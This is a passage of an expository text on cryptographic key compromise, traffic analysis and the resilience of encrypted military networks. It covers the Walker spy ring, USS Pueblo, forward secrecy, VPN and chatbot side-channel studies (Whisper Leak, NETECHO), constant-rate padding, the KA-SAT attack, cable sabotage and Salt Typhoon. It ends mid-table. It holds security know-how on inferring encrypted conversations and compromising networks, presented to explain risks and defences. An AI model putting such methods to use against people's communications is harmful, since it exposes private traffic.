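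Keys can be compromised at every stage, from generation to destruction. If the random numbers used to generate a key are predictable, as they were in Juniper's firewalls, the key provides no protection. Anyone who handles a key in readable form can copy it, and old keys can still be stolen if a custodian is slow to destroy them. Audits count the copies that ought to exist, so they don't reveal whether someone has photographed a key list. Schneier, in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, drew attention to a thesis by Laura Heath, a US Army major, who concluded that the Navy's audits could not have detected illicit copying even in theory.

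### What Walker sold

Walker joined the Navy in 1955 as a radioman. He gained a Top Secret cryptographic clearance, passed the psychological screening for people with access to nuclear weapons, and ran the radio room of a missile submarine. By October 1967 he was a watch officer at the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and short of money because his bar was doing badly. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) describes how he drove to Washington and walked into the Soviet embassy with documents from work, including the following month's settings for the KL-47, a rotor cipher machine. The KGB's station chief compared the documents with NSA papers from another spy, decided they were genuine and paid him a few thousand dollars.

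After that Walker photographed documents with a miniature camera and left the film in hiding places, usually twice a year. He was an authorised courier, so he could carry papers out of headquarters to his own room. The KGB gave him a device for reading the wiring of the KL-47's rotors. He also forged the papers showing his security clearance had been renewed.

When Walker retired in 1976, he had already recruited Jerry Whitworth, another Navy radioman, who left the service in 1983. Whitworth supplied photographs of five types of encryption machine and some of their key lists. Walker's brother and son supplied other documents.

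Walker later said that he had sold mostly old key lists, which the Navy guarded less carefully, and that the KGB had never pressed him for current ones. USNI News doubts that many experts believe him, and the first list he delivered was for the coming month. Old lists were also valuable, because the Soviet Union was recording American naval radio traffic and could use them to decrypt past messages.

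The FBI learned of Walker from his former wife in November 1984, not from an audit. The agent who interviewed her noted that she seemed to have been drinking and graded her information as not worth following up. A supervisor came across the report a month later during a routine check of inactive files, and the FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985.

### The machines from USS Pueblo

A stolen key is most useful to someone who also has the machine, or knows exactly how it works. On 23 January 1968, three months after Walker's visit to the embassy, North Korea captured the American spy ship USS Pueblo with four types of encryption machine aboard. The crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the machines with hammers and a fire axe, and left most of the pieces on the deck. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* concluded that the North Koreans could very probably assemble at least one working example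 of three of the four types, including the KW-7. Interrogating the ship's technicians saved the North Koreans an estimated three to six months of analysis.

NSA still rated the loss of the machines as a minimal threat to American communications, because an enemy would also need the keys, and NSA thought it unlikely, though possible, that an enemy would get them. It did not know that Walker had delivered a KW-7 key list earlier that month. Within two days of the capture, according to USNI News, a plane left North Korea for Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship. The Soviet Union now had the design as well as a supplier of keys. According to Crypto Museum, Oleg Kalugin, the KGB officer who first managed Walker, suggested that the capture may have happened because the Soviets wanted to study the machines in Walker's documents.

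The keys aboard the ship caused additional damage. The ship's orders, as listed in NSA (1969), allowed six books of key cards, but it was carrying 36. It still had keys for November and December 1967 that the custodian should have destroyed. The Navy had mailed a list authorising their destruction, but the post office returned it as undeliverable. The rules required the custodian to destroy the keys even without the list.

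The Navy could protect its future messages fairly quickly, but not the ones it had already sent. On 24 January it told all holders of the main keys to stop using them, and it replaced the keys for later months. Every station on a network had used the same key, so the loss of one small ship exposed a month of traffic on eight broadcasts to the fleet. North Korea could not have recorded that much, but the Soviet Union was collecting on a massive scale, and NSA thought the Soviets might match the captured keys to their recordings. Nobody reviewed the November and December traffic at the time because officials assumed, until the crew came home eleven months later, that those keys no longer existed.

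### What the Soviet Union gained

A month after the arrests, the head of the Navy, Admiral James Watkins, said the service had the problem "bounded". Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in August 1985, told the FBI that Walker's information had enabled the KGB to decipher more than a million messages. This often repeated figure comes from Yurchenko alone, and the KGB had briefed him on the case only so he could investigate how Walker was caught. Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, thought the number of messages the Soviets could read was probably much larger.

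The director of naval intelligence, Rear Admiral William Studeman, testified that the messages probably covered ship locations, operations, intelligence and plans. Smith, a Navy captain, doubted that most of them had much tactical value, since they were probably months old by the time the Soviets read them, which fits with two deliveries a year. Smith thought the worst damage came from what the Soviet navy learned about its own inferiority and about the next generation of American weapons. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger also said Walker's spying had brought the Soviets significant gains in naval warfare.

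Former KGB officers disagree about whether Walker's spying affected the Vietnam War. Kalugin said that North Vietnam benefited. Boris Solomatin, the station chief who recruited Walker and later helped decide what to share with allies, said that Moscow passed on little, and only in general terms, to protect its source.

The Navy had hints that the Soviets were reading its messages. Soviet ships kept turning up at exactly the right place and time to watch US exercises, and Rich Haver, one of the Navy's most experienced analysts, privately wondered whether its communications were secure. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or patterns in supplies. Smith compares this with the German navy, which went on trusting its Enigma machines throughout the Second World War while Britain read its messages. In both cases the organisation responsible for the ciphers had reasons not to suspect them,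 and replacing them would have been extremely expensive. New machines wouldn't have helped the US Navy, because Walker and Whitworth would have sold the keys to those too.

### Old recordings and forward secrecy

Walker's key lists were an early form of pre-placed keys, which someone makes in advance and gives to every member of a group. Pre-placed keys suit broadcasts to ships at sea, which can listen without transmitting and revealing their position. But anyone who obtains a copy of a key can decrypt everything the group sent under it.

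Over-the-air rekeying delivers new keys without a courier. An operator sends a new key k′ over the existing link, encrypted under a separate key-encryption key K, so the message is E(K, k′). This makes it practical to change keys often, but a thief who obtains K and has recorded the rekeying messages can recover every key sent that way and decrypt the traffic those keys protected.

With public-key exchange, two encryptors agree on a temporary session key that no courier or custodian handles. In the earlier example with small numbers, Alice and Bob sent each other 17 and 11 and kept 7 and 9 secret. If they erase 7, 9 and the session key afterwards, nobody can steal them later to decrypt a recording of the session. Alice and Bob keep their signing keys for years, but use them only to show who sent the 17 and the 11. Someone who steals a long-term key therefore can't use it to read earlier sessions,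 a property called forward secrecy. Forward secrecy fails if the devices don't erase the temporary values, or if someone can compute those values from the public ones, as a large quantum computer could.

| What the thief copies | Recorded traffic it opens | Future traffic at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-placed shared key | Everything the group sent under it | Everything, until the group changes the key |
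| Key-encryption key | Everything sent under keys it delivered | The same, until someone replaces it by another route |
| One session key | That session so far | The rest of that session |
| One device's signing key, with forward secrecy | None | Sessions in which the thief impersonates the device |

### One week on fifty sites

Suppose 50 sites all exchange traffic with each other, which makes 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs. They could all share one key that changes weekly, or each pair could agree on a new session key every day. The second design has 1,225 × 7 = 8,575 sessions a week, which we assume for simplicity carry equal traffic.

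| What the thief copies | Daily sessions it opens | Share of the week's traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shared weekly key, from any site | 8,575 | 100% |
| One session key | 1 | 0.01% |
| All of one site's session keys for a day | 49 | 0.6% |
| All of one site's session keys for the week | 343 | 4% |

A thief could also steal the shared key from any of the 50 sites that hold it. If each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaks it that year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 percent.

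A spy in Walker's position could expose a year of the whole network's traffic by copying 52 keys. With separate session keys, the same spy would have to extract 49 × 364 = 17,836 keys from an encryptor designed not to release them. Those keys would decrypt only the 4 percent of traffic that starts or ends at the spy's own site, and a cleared insider might already be able to read much of that traffic on the red side.

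### What changed after Walker

After the arrests, a Pentagon commission examined the controls on people who handled keys. Guidry (1985) reported in *Codes protected poorly, Pentagon panel warns* that the commission found no special eligibility rules for them. The services formally monitored the reliability only of people with access to nuclear weapons. The commission's report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets*, included a section on special controls for access to cryptographic material. Walker had passed the nuclear screening, so extending it to everyone who handled keys might not have excluded him.

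The best-known safeguard associated with the case is two-person integrity. Two authorised people generally have to be present whenever anyone handles Top Secret keys, and the safe has two locks so that neither can open it alone. This makes it much harder to photograph a key list during a quiet night watch. The rule does not stop two people who are working together, which is a serious weakness against someone like Walker, who was good at recruiting accomplices.

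Electronic distribution has removed much of the paper. The Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) let custodians receive and account for keys by computer. Its successor, the Key Management Infrastructure (KMI), has central sites run by NSA and client workstations around the world. *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a third version meant to prepare for moving the top two tiers of EKMS into KMI. The second version was already in use. NSA authorised its full deployment in November 2019, although DOT&E noted recurring staff shortages.

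DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives mixed results for the third version. Testers examined its initial release between October 2024 and January 2025. Users could order, generate and transfer keys, so DOT&E rated the release effective except for over-the-network keying, which an upgrade had broken. It rated the release unsuitable for operations because of problems with support, training and upkeep. DOT&E had warned in its earlier report that NSA's test copy of KMI did not match the live system, so users might miss faults before a release. That may be how the fault in the upgrade was missed. The programme does not expect a decision on full deployment before fiscal 2027.

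These faults mainly affect service. A site that cannot get new keys over the network may have to wait for a courier. It would be more serious if an intruder could steal keys from KMI. In March, DOT&E could not say whether that was possible because testers had not yet carried out the cyber assessment.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Handling, Controlling, and Accounting of Controlled Cryptographic Items* (2024) was more favourable, finding that all seven of the Pentagon's central accounting offices complied with the rules. But the evaluation covered encryption equipment rather than keys, and good record-keeping is weak evidence that nobody has copied anything.

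Electronic distribution also concentrates the risk in fewer people and machines. Custodians still load keys into some encryptors by hand, and they could copy any key that is readable when they load it. Some newer equipment keeps the key encrypted until it is inside the encryptor.

Networks that negotiate their keys depend on certificate authorities, which sign the certificates that devices use to recognise each other. The Pentagon's certificate system issues certificates to people and equipment on SIPRNet. A thief with an authority's signing key could make a certificate for a fake encryptor, place that device between two real ones and read the traffic as it passed. The stolen key would not decrypt traffic recorded earlier, and the thief would have to interfere with a live link, which is riskier than listening to one.

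Management workstations are just as attractive a target, because an intruder who controls one may be able to add a false site to an encryptor's list of partners or load a key the intruder already knows. CSfC uses separate workstations and authorities for its two layers, which limits the damage from a single theft as long as different people run each set.

### Keys behind a physical gap

A physically isolated site still has keys to protect, even though it has no link encryptors to load. It should encrypt its disks, its backups and any drive that leaves with a courier. Its staff need login credentials, and it has to check signatures on software carried in. Walker's key lists would have been almost useless against such a site, because the Soviets got their ciphertext by intercepting radio transmissions.

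Stored data has the disadvantage that its keys must last as long as the data. An encryptor can erase a session key within hours, but a site must keep the key to a ten-year archive for ten years or the archive becomes unreadable. Backups therefore cannot have forward secrecy. If one key protects 50 drives, a single copy of that key can decrypt them all. A site can give each drive its own key and encrypt those keys under a master key in a tamper-resistant device, but then someone has to guard the master key and keep a spare. Changing a drive's key after a theft does not help, because the thief's copy is still encrypted under the old key.

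An encrypted network needs link keys as well as all these storage keys, so a physical gap is safer on this point. Forward secrecy makes this advantage much smaller than it would have been in 1967, at least for traffic that someone has already recorded. The gap's main remaining advantage is that an outsider has no link over which to attack the certificate authorities and management workstations.

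## What an observer learns from traffic it cannot read

Someone with access to the fibre can record every packet an encryptor sends without breaking the encryptor or stealing its keys. When the logistics officer in Virginia emails Germany, this observer sees the addresses of the two encryptors and the time, direction and length of each packet. With the public IPsec settings described earlier, the observer can subtract the fixed overhead to get the size of the original packet to within three bytes. The outer header may also carry a priority mark, which routers use to decide what to send first, because ordinary IPsec copies it from the packet inside. The packet counter is readable too, so an observer who sees one packet at nine o'clock and another at ten can subtract the first count from the second to find how many packets went through the tunnel in that hour.

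Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from the details of traffic that encryption leaves visible. Intelligence agencies can collect these details without breaking any encryption. A leaked NSA document, *Description of the Processing of VPN Data Packets through TURMOIL*, describes a filter that picks out IPsec packets by the protocol number in their outer headers. To avoid overloading the next machine, the filter keeps only one packet in 16, which it selects by the last four bits of the packet counter.

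### The warning before HMS Glorious

Traffic analysis gave the Royal Navy a warning in 1940, when Britain could not read the German navy's current Enigma messages. Harry Hinsley of the Bletchley Park codebreaking centre studied who was transmitting, on which frequencies and how often. He noticed unusual activity around the exits from the Baltic and told the Admiralty that large German warships were probably about to move towards Norway. The Admiralty did not warn its ships. On 8 June the battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau sank the aircraft carrier HMS Glorious and two destroyers, killing more than 1,500 men.

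The case also shows the limits of the method. Hinsley could not say which ships were moving, where exactly they were going or why. The Admiralty was reluctant to act on a pattern without a readable message to support it, though its officers took him more seriously afterwards.

### Recognising applications through a VPN

Most recent research concerns virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted tunnels that often serve one person or household. *Matched-View Cross-Domain Evaluation of WireGuard VPN Traffic Classification Using Early-Flow Fingerprints* (Razooqi and Pekar, 2026) examined whether a classifier trained on ordinary traffic still works on the same traffic inside a tunnel. Earlier researchers had usually recorded the two kinds of traffic in separate sessions, so if a classifier did worse on the VPN traffic, they could not tell whether the tunnel was responsible or the users had done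 different things.

Razooqi and Pekar simultaneously recorded the unencrypted and encrypted sides of a WireGuard tunnel, a popular type of VPN. They collected about 80 hours of traffic from 10 devices in one home and matched more than 99.9 percent of the unencrypted packets with their encrypted versions. That gave them 226,281 flows, each a single exchange between two programs, in 14 categories such as web, email and internet calls. They trained their classifiers only on the unencrypted traffic.

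The best classifier was a neural network that used the direction, size and spacing of the first 50 packets in each flow. On average across the categories, it recognised 98 percent of the encrypted flows. Two simpler models given the same measurements scored 60 and 75 percent, and always guessing the same category would score 7 percent. But more than half of the flows the network labelled as email were something else.

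The test was easier than a real observer's task in two ways. The encrypted flows were the same ones the network had trained on, seen from the other side of the tunnel, so the result shows how little the tunnel disguises a flow, not how well the network would recognise a new one. The researchers also used their inside recording to sort the encrypted packets, whereas an outsider sees one stream between two addresses and would have to separate it into flows first.

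*GETA* (Gunasekara, Masood and Kanhere, 2026) examined how well traffic analysis transfers to new settings by training on one dataset and testing on another. It used nine public datasets, which included traffic from 150 Android apps recorded through four commercial VPNs. Its system adapts to a new network from a handful of labelled examples and did better than earlier methods. An observer may therefore not need a large training set for each target, but would still need a few labelled examples, which are hard to get for a classified network.

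### Splitting the leak into size, direction and timing

Information theory offers a way to measure how much such patterns reveal. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, published in September, split the total into three parts:

I(X;Y) = I(X;Y_size) + I(X;Y_dir | Y_size) + I(X;Y_time | Y_size, Y_dir)

X is the secret, such as which website someone is visiting, and Y is everything the observer can measure. I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which Y reduces the observer's uncertainty about X. The first term on the right is what packet sizes alone reveal. The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is what directions add once the observer knows the sizes, and the third is what timing adds once the observer knows both. The terms always sum to the total, but the split depends on their order, because information shared by several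 measurements is counted under whichever comes first.

Liu and colleagues tried this on recorded visits to 95 websites through Tor, an anonymity network. Tor sends data in 512-byte cells, so an observer learns almost nothing from size. They therefore used three simple measurements of direction and timing, and compared undefended traffic with traffic defended by FRONT, which adds dummy packets.

| Measurement, in order | Undefended (bits) | With FRONT (bits) |
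| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of packets that are incoming | 0.637 | 0.236 |
| Average gap between packets | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| How often the direction reverses | 0.219 | 0.200 |
| Total | 0.874 | 0.457 |

Identifying one site out of 95 equally likely ones takes about 6.6 bits of information. Learning 0.874 bits is roughly like narrowing the list to 52 sites, or about 69 with FRONT. FRONT sent 41 percent more packets and removed most of the first leak, but it left the other two almost unchanged. This helps explain why defences that hide only one feature tend to fail, since an attacker can switch to another.

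These totals are far below what a good attacker could learn, because three numbers are a crude summary of a whole visit. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) cites a 2018 experiment on 100 websites in which a full set of measurements yielded about 6.6 of a possible 6.64 bits.

### Whisper Leak and encrypted chatbots

Chatbots usually send their answers a few letters or words at a time. Each piece goes out in its own encrypted record, which is as long as the text plus a constant. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these records reveal the subject of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one to 28 language models about 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted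 replies.

For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how many of its alarms are correct. Guessing would score about 50 percent. McDonald and Bar Or then estimated the results if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. They projected that, for 17 of the 28 models, an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

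That projection goes further than the data support. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had raised a false alarm, the true rate could be about 1 in 4,000. In real traffic, that would mean two or three false alarms for every conversation about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a cautious reading.

The paper also tests three defences. Adding random padding lowered the score for one model from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Sending five pieces of text at a time lowered the score for a second model from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, although it worked much better for most of the other models tested. Inserting fake packets lowered the second model's score from 98.1 to 93.3 percent and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their replies.

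In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct whole conversations, not just their topics, in medical and legal applications. Their attacker first used the same application as an ordinary customer to collect examples, then had a language model write text that fitted the victim's traffic. They report recovering about 70 percent of the information in each conversation on average. Only one of the seven common set-ups they examined had full defences. The narrow subject matter helped the attacker, since a medical questionnaire allows fewer plausible conversations than a general chatbot.

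### Thousands of users in one tunnel

All these experiments follow one person's activity, or one flow that the researchers had already isolated. An encryptor at the edge of a military base combines the traffic of everyone behind it, so an observer cannot tell which packets belong to whom.

Suppose 2,000 people on a base each use 1 megabit per second on average, with a standard deviation of 2 megabits per second. If they act independently, their total traffic averages 2 gigabits per second, with a standard deviation of √2,000 × 2, or about 89 megabits per second. One person starting a video call at 5 megabits per second is too small a change to detect against that variation. But if a crisis makes 500 people each use an extra megabit per second, the total rises by 500 megabits per second, more than five standard deviations. Mixing traffic therefore hides individuals well but is poor at hiding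 collective behaviour, which usually interests a military observer more.

Several things therefore remain visible:

- Surges show that something has happened, or is about to. An observer who has watched for months knows what a normal Tuesday looks like.
- The amount of traffic between each pair of encryptors shows which sites work together. A new tunnel between a headquarters and a small airfield may reveal a plan before any aircraft arrive.
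- The daily rhythm shows working hours, shift changes and whether a site has started to work through the night.

Packet sizes can also remain visible after traffic is mixed. With the settings used earlier, a compressed phone call appears as one 116-byte packet every 20 milliseconds in each direction. If an observer counts 6,000 packets of that size per second in one direction, about 120 people are probably on the phone, although other packets of the same length make the count less certain. Priority marks may also help the observer separate voice from email.

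Mixing also requires many people to be using the network at once. A six-person outpost, or a laboratory where one researcher is using a model at three in the morning, is much closer to the conditions in the experiments.

### Padding, dummy traffic and constant rates

The simplest defence is to pad every packet to the same length. IPsec has long allowed this, but in its original form each outer packet carries only one inner packet, so padding a 60-byte voice packet to 1,500 bytes makes it 25 times larger. Padding also leaves the number and timing of packets visible. Encryptors can add dummy packets to obscure both, but the FRONT results show that adding them at random hides only part of the pattern.

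Sending at a constant rate hides much more. *RFC 9347* (Hopps) defines an internet standard for this, IP Traffic Flow Security (IP-TFS). The encryptor sends packets of one fixed size at fixed intervals. It fills each with whatever data is waiting, which may be several small packets or part of a large one, and adds padding only when it runs out. The sending rate is the chosen bandwidth divided by the packet size. For 10 gigabits per second and 1,500-byte packets, that is 10¹⁰ ÷ 12,000, or about 833,000 packets per second, so data waits only about a microsecond for the next packet. By default, the encryptor does not copy priority marks to the outer packets.

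| Visible on the line | Ordinary IPsec tunnel | Constant-rate tunnel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addresses of the encryptors | Yes | Yes |
| Volume and direction of real data | Yes | No |
| Timing of real data | Yes | No |
| Original packet size | Nearly exact | No |
| Priority marks | Usually | Not by default |

The amount of padding needed to keep a link full depends on how busy the link is. A 10-gigabit link that averages 20 percent use carries 2 gigabits per second of real data, or 21.6 terabytes a day. If the encryptor keeps the link full, it sends 108 terabytes a day, five times as much. On a leased line with a flat fee, the extra bytes may cost nothing, but nobody else can use the spare capacity. On a satellite channel that many units share, the waste would be hard to justify.

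A lower constant rate saves capacity but delays traffic when demand exceeds it. Suppose the operator fixes the rate at 4 gigabits per second and demand rises from 2 to 6 for ten minutes. The encryptor falls behind by 2 gigabits every second and builds a queue of 150 gigabytes, so the last data to arrive wait five minutes. In practice, it would probably drop much of this traffic. Operators can instead change the rate on a timetable, such as a higher rate during office hours, so that an observer learns only the timetable.

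Hiding which sites work together takes even more capacity. In a network of 50 sites, each site has a tunnel to each of the other 49, and every tunnel must run at a rate unrelated to demand. If a site divides a 10-gigabit line equally, each tunnel gets about 204 megabits per second, and a busy tunnel can't use the spare capacity of an idle one.

Hopps also allows a strict constant rate only where the user has full administrative control over the whole path, because an encryptor that never slows down can crowd out other people's traffic. This permits it on an agency's own fibre but not on the public internet. A leased wavelength is less clear, since the carrier runs the equipment but no other customer shares the capacity. Without full control, the encryptor must slow down when the network is congested. An observer can see the rate change, but this reveals little as long as the hidden traffic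 is not itself causing the congestion.

Software support is incomplete. According to *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, part of the documentation for the widely used free IPsec program strongSwan, Linux can combine and split packets in the new format but does not yet pad them or send them at a constant rate. The setting that turns the format on is still called "iptfs", and the connection falls back to an ordinary tunnel if the other end doesn't support the format. An administrator could easily believe the traffic pattern was hidden when it was not.

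Less is public about government equipment. CNSS includes "traffic protection" in its definition of a HAIPE, and HAIPEs offer optional padding. Older link encryptors typically sent a continuous stream of encrypted bits on a dedicated circuit, even when there was no data to send, so a busy line looked the same as an idle one. SIPRNet probably lost some of that protection when it moved to packet encryptors. The Pentagon put a second layer of encryption on whole links overseas, which may have restored the protection on those links.

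### Whether some leakage is inevitable

In their February paper, Liu and colleagues argue that an efficient encrypted network must leak something. For two equally likely activities, they prove that

I(X;Y) ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) × (ρ(Δ − 2LC) / 2)²

Δ is how much the two activities differ, before encryption, in some measurable feature such as total bytes. C is the average distortion that padding, delay and the network add to the traffic, and L is how sensitive the feature is to distortion. ρ is the share of the remaining difference that the observer's equipment preserves. In the paper's example, ρ is 0.8, Δ is 1 and LC is 0.2. The leak is then at least 0.04 bits, and the best possible observer identifies the activity correctly at least 62 percent of the time. If the observer watches the same activity repeatedly, even a small leak makes the observer nearly certain.

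The proof holds only if 2LC is smaller than Δ, so the defences must not distort the traffic too much. Constant-rate sending breaks that condition. An ideal constant-rate encryptor produces the same stream whether the staff are idle or preparing an invasion, so Y does not depend on X and leaks nothing about their activity. Liu and colleagues treat such padding as inefficient, and point out that some constant-rate defences for web browsing more than double the bandwidth. Their theorem therefore applies to networks whose owners won't accept the extra bandwidth, but a ministry with spare capacity on a leased line may well accept it.

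Real equipment falls somewhat short of the ideal. If an encryptor sends packets slightly late when its processor is busy, an observer can infer the processor's load from the delays. The observer can also see the addresses, the link's capacity and any outage. If the operators raise the rate by hand the day before an exercise, they reveal that an exercise is coming.

### A training run seen from outside

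None of these researchers recorded an AI training run spread over several sites, so we can only infer what an observer could learn from one. Each site typically trains on its own share of the data, exchanges model updates with the other sites, and repeats. Unless the sites sent data at a constant rate, these exchanges would probably appear as large bursts in both directions at regular intervals, day and night. Mixing them with office traffic would hide little, because the bursts would be far larger.

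An observer could probably tell how many sites were taking part and when the run began and ended, but could not learn the weights. A break in the regular bursts of traffic would suggest a failure. A large one-way transfer after the run, to data centres that serve customers, might mean a release was near. The size of each burst would give a rough idea of the model's size, but the observer would have to make guesses about the method. If each site sends 2 terabytes at a time, the model could have a trillion parameters at two bytes each, or four trillion if the company compresses them to half a byte each.

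Sending at a constant rate adds proportionally less traffic to a training link than to an office network, because the training link is likely to be busier. At 80 percent use, keeping the link full means sending only 1.25 times as many bytes. A physical gap removes the traffic altogether, but it confines the run to one site, and the electricity company would still see the run start and stop.

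## Whether shared links stay up

Encryption can keep a message secret and reveal tampering, but it can't ensure that the message arrives. If an anchor cuts the cable between Virginia and Germany and there is no other route, a logistics officer's email between the two won't get through. Users of an encrypted network don't have to trust the companies that run its lines, but they still need those lines to work.

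Official figures on how far the US military depends on commercial carriers are mostly old. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission, a government advisory panel, said that over 95 percent of defence and intelligence voice and data traffic used the public telephone system. That figure included ordinary phone calls, so it is weak evidence about SIPRNet today. In 2005 the Congressional Budget Office found that most links in the DISN core were leased. Jill Gallagher (2022), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, gives no percentage but describes "heavy reliance on commercial undersea cables" by several groups of users, including the military for some of its communications.

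### How links fail

Cable cuts are the most familiar cause of outages, but a carrier's own mistakes can also cause them. In July 2022 a configuration error at Rogers, a Canadian carrier, cut off more than 12 million customers, many for most of a day, and a second Rogers line would not have kept them connected.

An attacker can also flood a line with junk. If 20 gigabits per second of junk heads for a 10-gigabit line that already carries 2 gigabits of real traffic, routers must discard more than half of all packets, both real and junk. The encryptor at the far end rejects the junk that gets through, but it cannot recover the real packets the routers dropped. A leased circuit with no route from the internet avoids this unless the attacker is inside the carrier's network.

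Routing is another weak point. Networks on the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and they often accept each other's announcements without checking them. For roughly 18 minutes on 8 April 2010, China Telecom passed on false routes for about 15 percent of the internet's destinations, including addresses of the US armed services. A false route to an encryptor's black-side address could send a tunnel's packets through another country or lose them. The danger is greatest for tunnels over the public internet, because BGP does not control the path of a leased wavelength.

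### KA-SAT

The attack on KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband in Europe, disabled equipment on the ground. Viasat, the operator, described it in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). At about 03:02 UTC on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over about 45 minutes.

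In the 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network, the attackers got in through a badly configured VPN appliance and reached the part of the network that staff used to manage it. From there they sent legitimate management commands to tens of thousands of home modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, which left the modems unable to connect. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, also lists the management system and the modems' files as the targets.

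Viasat says the network was largely stable within hours and fully stable within several days, but many customers waited longer to get back online. A factory reset could repair a modem, but the company found it quicker to replace many of them and had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by 30 March. Most of the previously active modems in Ukraine had gone offline. In Germany, the operator of about 5,800 wind turbines lost its remote connection to them, although they kept generating electricity.

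Viasat reported no effect on the government users it managed directly and no evidence that anyone had read customers' data. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first called the attack a huge loss for communications. He later said it had done less harm to the military because satellite was mainly a backup to land lines. A government encryptor behind one of the disabled modems would have kept a unit's data secret but would not have kept the unit connected.

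### Submarine cables

Damage to submarine cables is routine. Nikolich and Gallo (2026), in *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?*, report 150 to 200 faults a year, mostly from accidents involving fishing gear or anchors, and about 22 ships able to repair them. That is seven to nine repairs per ship per year, which the fleet can manage when the faults are spread out. While a ship is on its way, operators move traffic to spare capacity on other cables.

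The effect of a cut depends largely on the alternatives:

- A fault put the West Africa Cable System out of service from 29 October to 16 November. Congo Telecom stayed connected over its backup routes, according to Telecompaper's *WACS subsea cable completes repairs after 29 October disruption*.
- Pakistan waited ten days for engineers to restore its link to another system, as Tanner, in *SEA-ME-WE 5 connectivity to Pakistan restored after latest failure*, reported.
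- Damage to a cable between Syria and Egypt severely disrupted internet service across Syria. The state operator called it sabotage, according to Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*.
- In 2022 a volcanic eruption isolated Tonga for five weeks, and full repairs took almost 18 months. Damage to five of Vietnam's international cables in early 2023 took nine months to repair fully. Nikolich and Gallo use both cases to show what happens when several faults come together or few routes exist.

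Such losses have also disrupted military operations. In late 2008, drone flights from Balad air base in Iraq fell from hundreds a day to tens because the base unexpectedly lost bandwidth and most drones could not send video back to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Tumult in the deep*. The cause was probably the break in cables under the Mediterranean that December.

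States now openly threaten cables or practise attacking them. In spring 2026, Russian submersibles off Norway simulated an attack on the two cables to Svalbard, which has a satellite ground station. Britain, Norway and the United States disrupted the exercise. In November, Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) described at least four vessels that reportedly slowed, circled and switched off their tracking systems near cables in the Gulf. No damage was reported in either case.

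Damage from a deliberate campaign would be much harder to repair than damage from the usual accidents, because an attacker only has to cut cables faster than ships can mend them. The US Navy retired its own cable ship in 2025. Repairs in part of the Pacific rely on three operators, one of which is under Chinese state control and could refuse to sail. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Undersea Telecommunication Cables* found that the United States relied mainly on private owners to protect their cables. In testimony quoted by The Washington Times (2025), Mr Fraser said satellites could not replace the roughly 20 cables between Europe and North America if many failed. He wanted ten more repair ships at about $300 million each.

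### Salt Typhoon and the hostile carrier

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, broke into telecoms carriers in a campaign that became public in autumn 2024. Bloomberg's Ryan Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the group breached at least nine large US providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the total at hundreds of companies, including Viasat. Lumen runs DISA's fibre backbone, but a breach of the company does not show that the intruders reached the military's fibre. The group wanted phone records and intelligence on senior officials, and there is no public sign that it tried to cause outages, though someone who controls a carrier's routers probably could.

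Congress published its latest findings in August in *Stranger Pings* (Select Committee on China, 2026). Three Chinese state carriers kept equipment and network connections inside the United States after US regulators denied or revoked their licences. Investigators counted 108,891 occasions between January 2018 and May 2025 when networks linked to mainland China or Hong Kong announced American addresses without authorisation, though the committee accepts that some may have been mistakes. One of the carriers kept no traffic logs in the United States, so investigators could not reconstruct what happened to its traffic. *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say the accusations have no factual basis. The committee has good evidence that the carriers had the opportunity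 to divert traffic, but much weaker evidence that they did so on purpose.

In November it emerged that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had commissioned a 2022 report that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecoms networks, then withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the hacks by setting security standards. His claim is hard to judge, because two former officials told Bloomberg that the intruders did not get in through SS7, an old telephone signalling protocol that was among the weaknesses in the report, so fixing SS7 alone would not have kept them out.

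A carrier that is hostile, or that hostile intruders control, can do the following to an encrypted tunnel:

| Action | Result |
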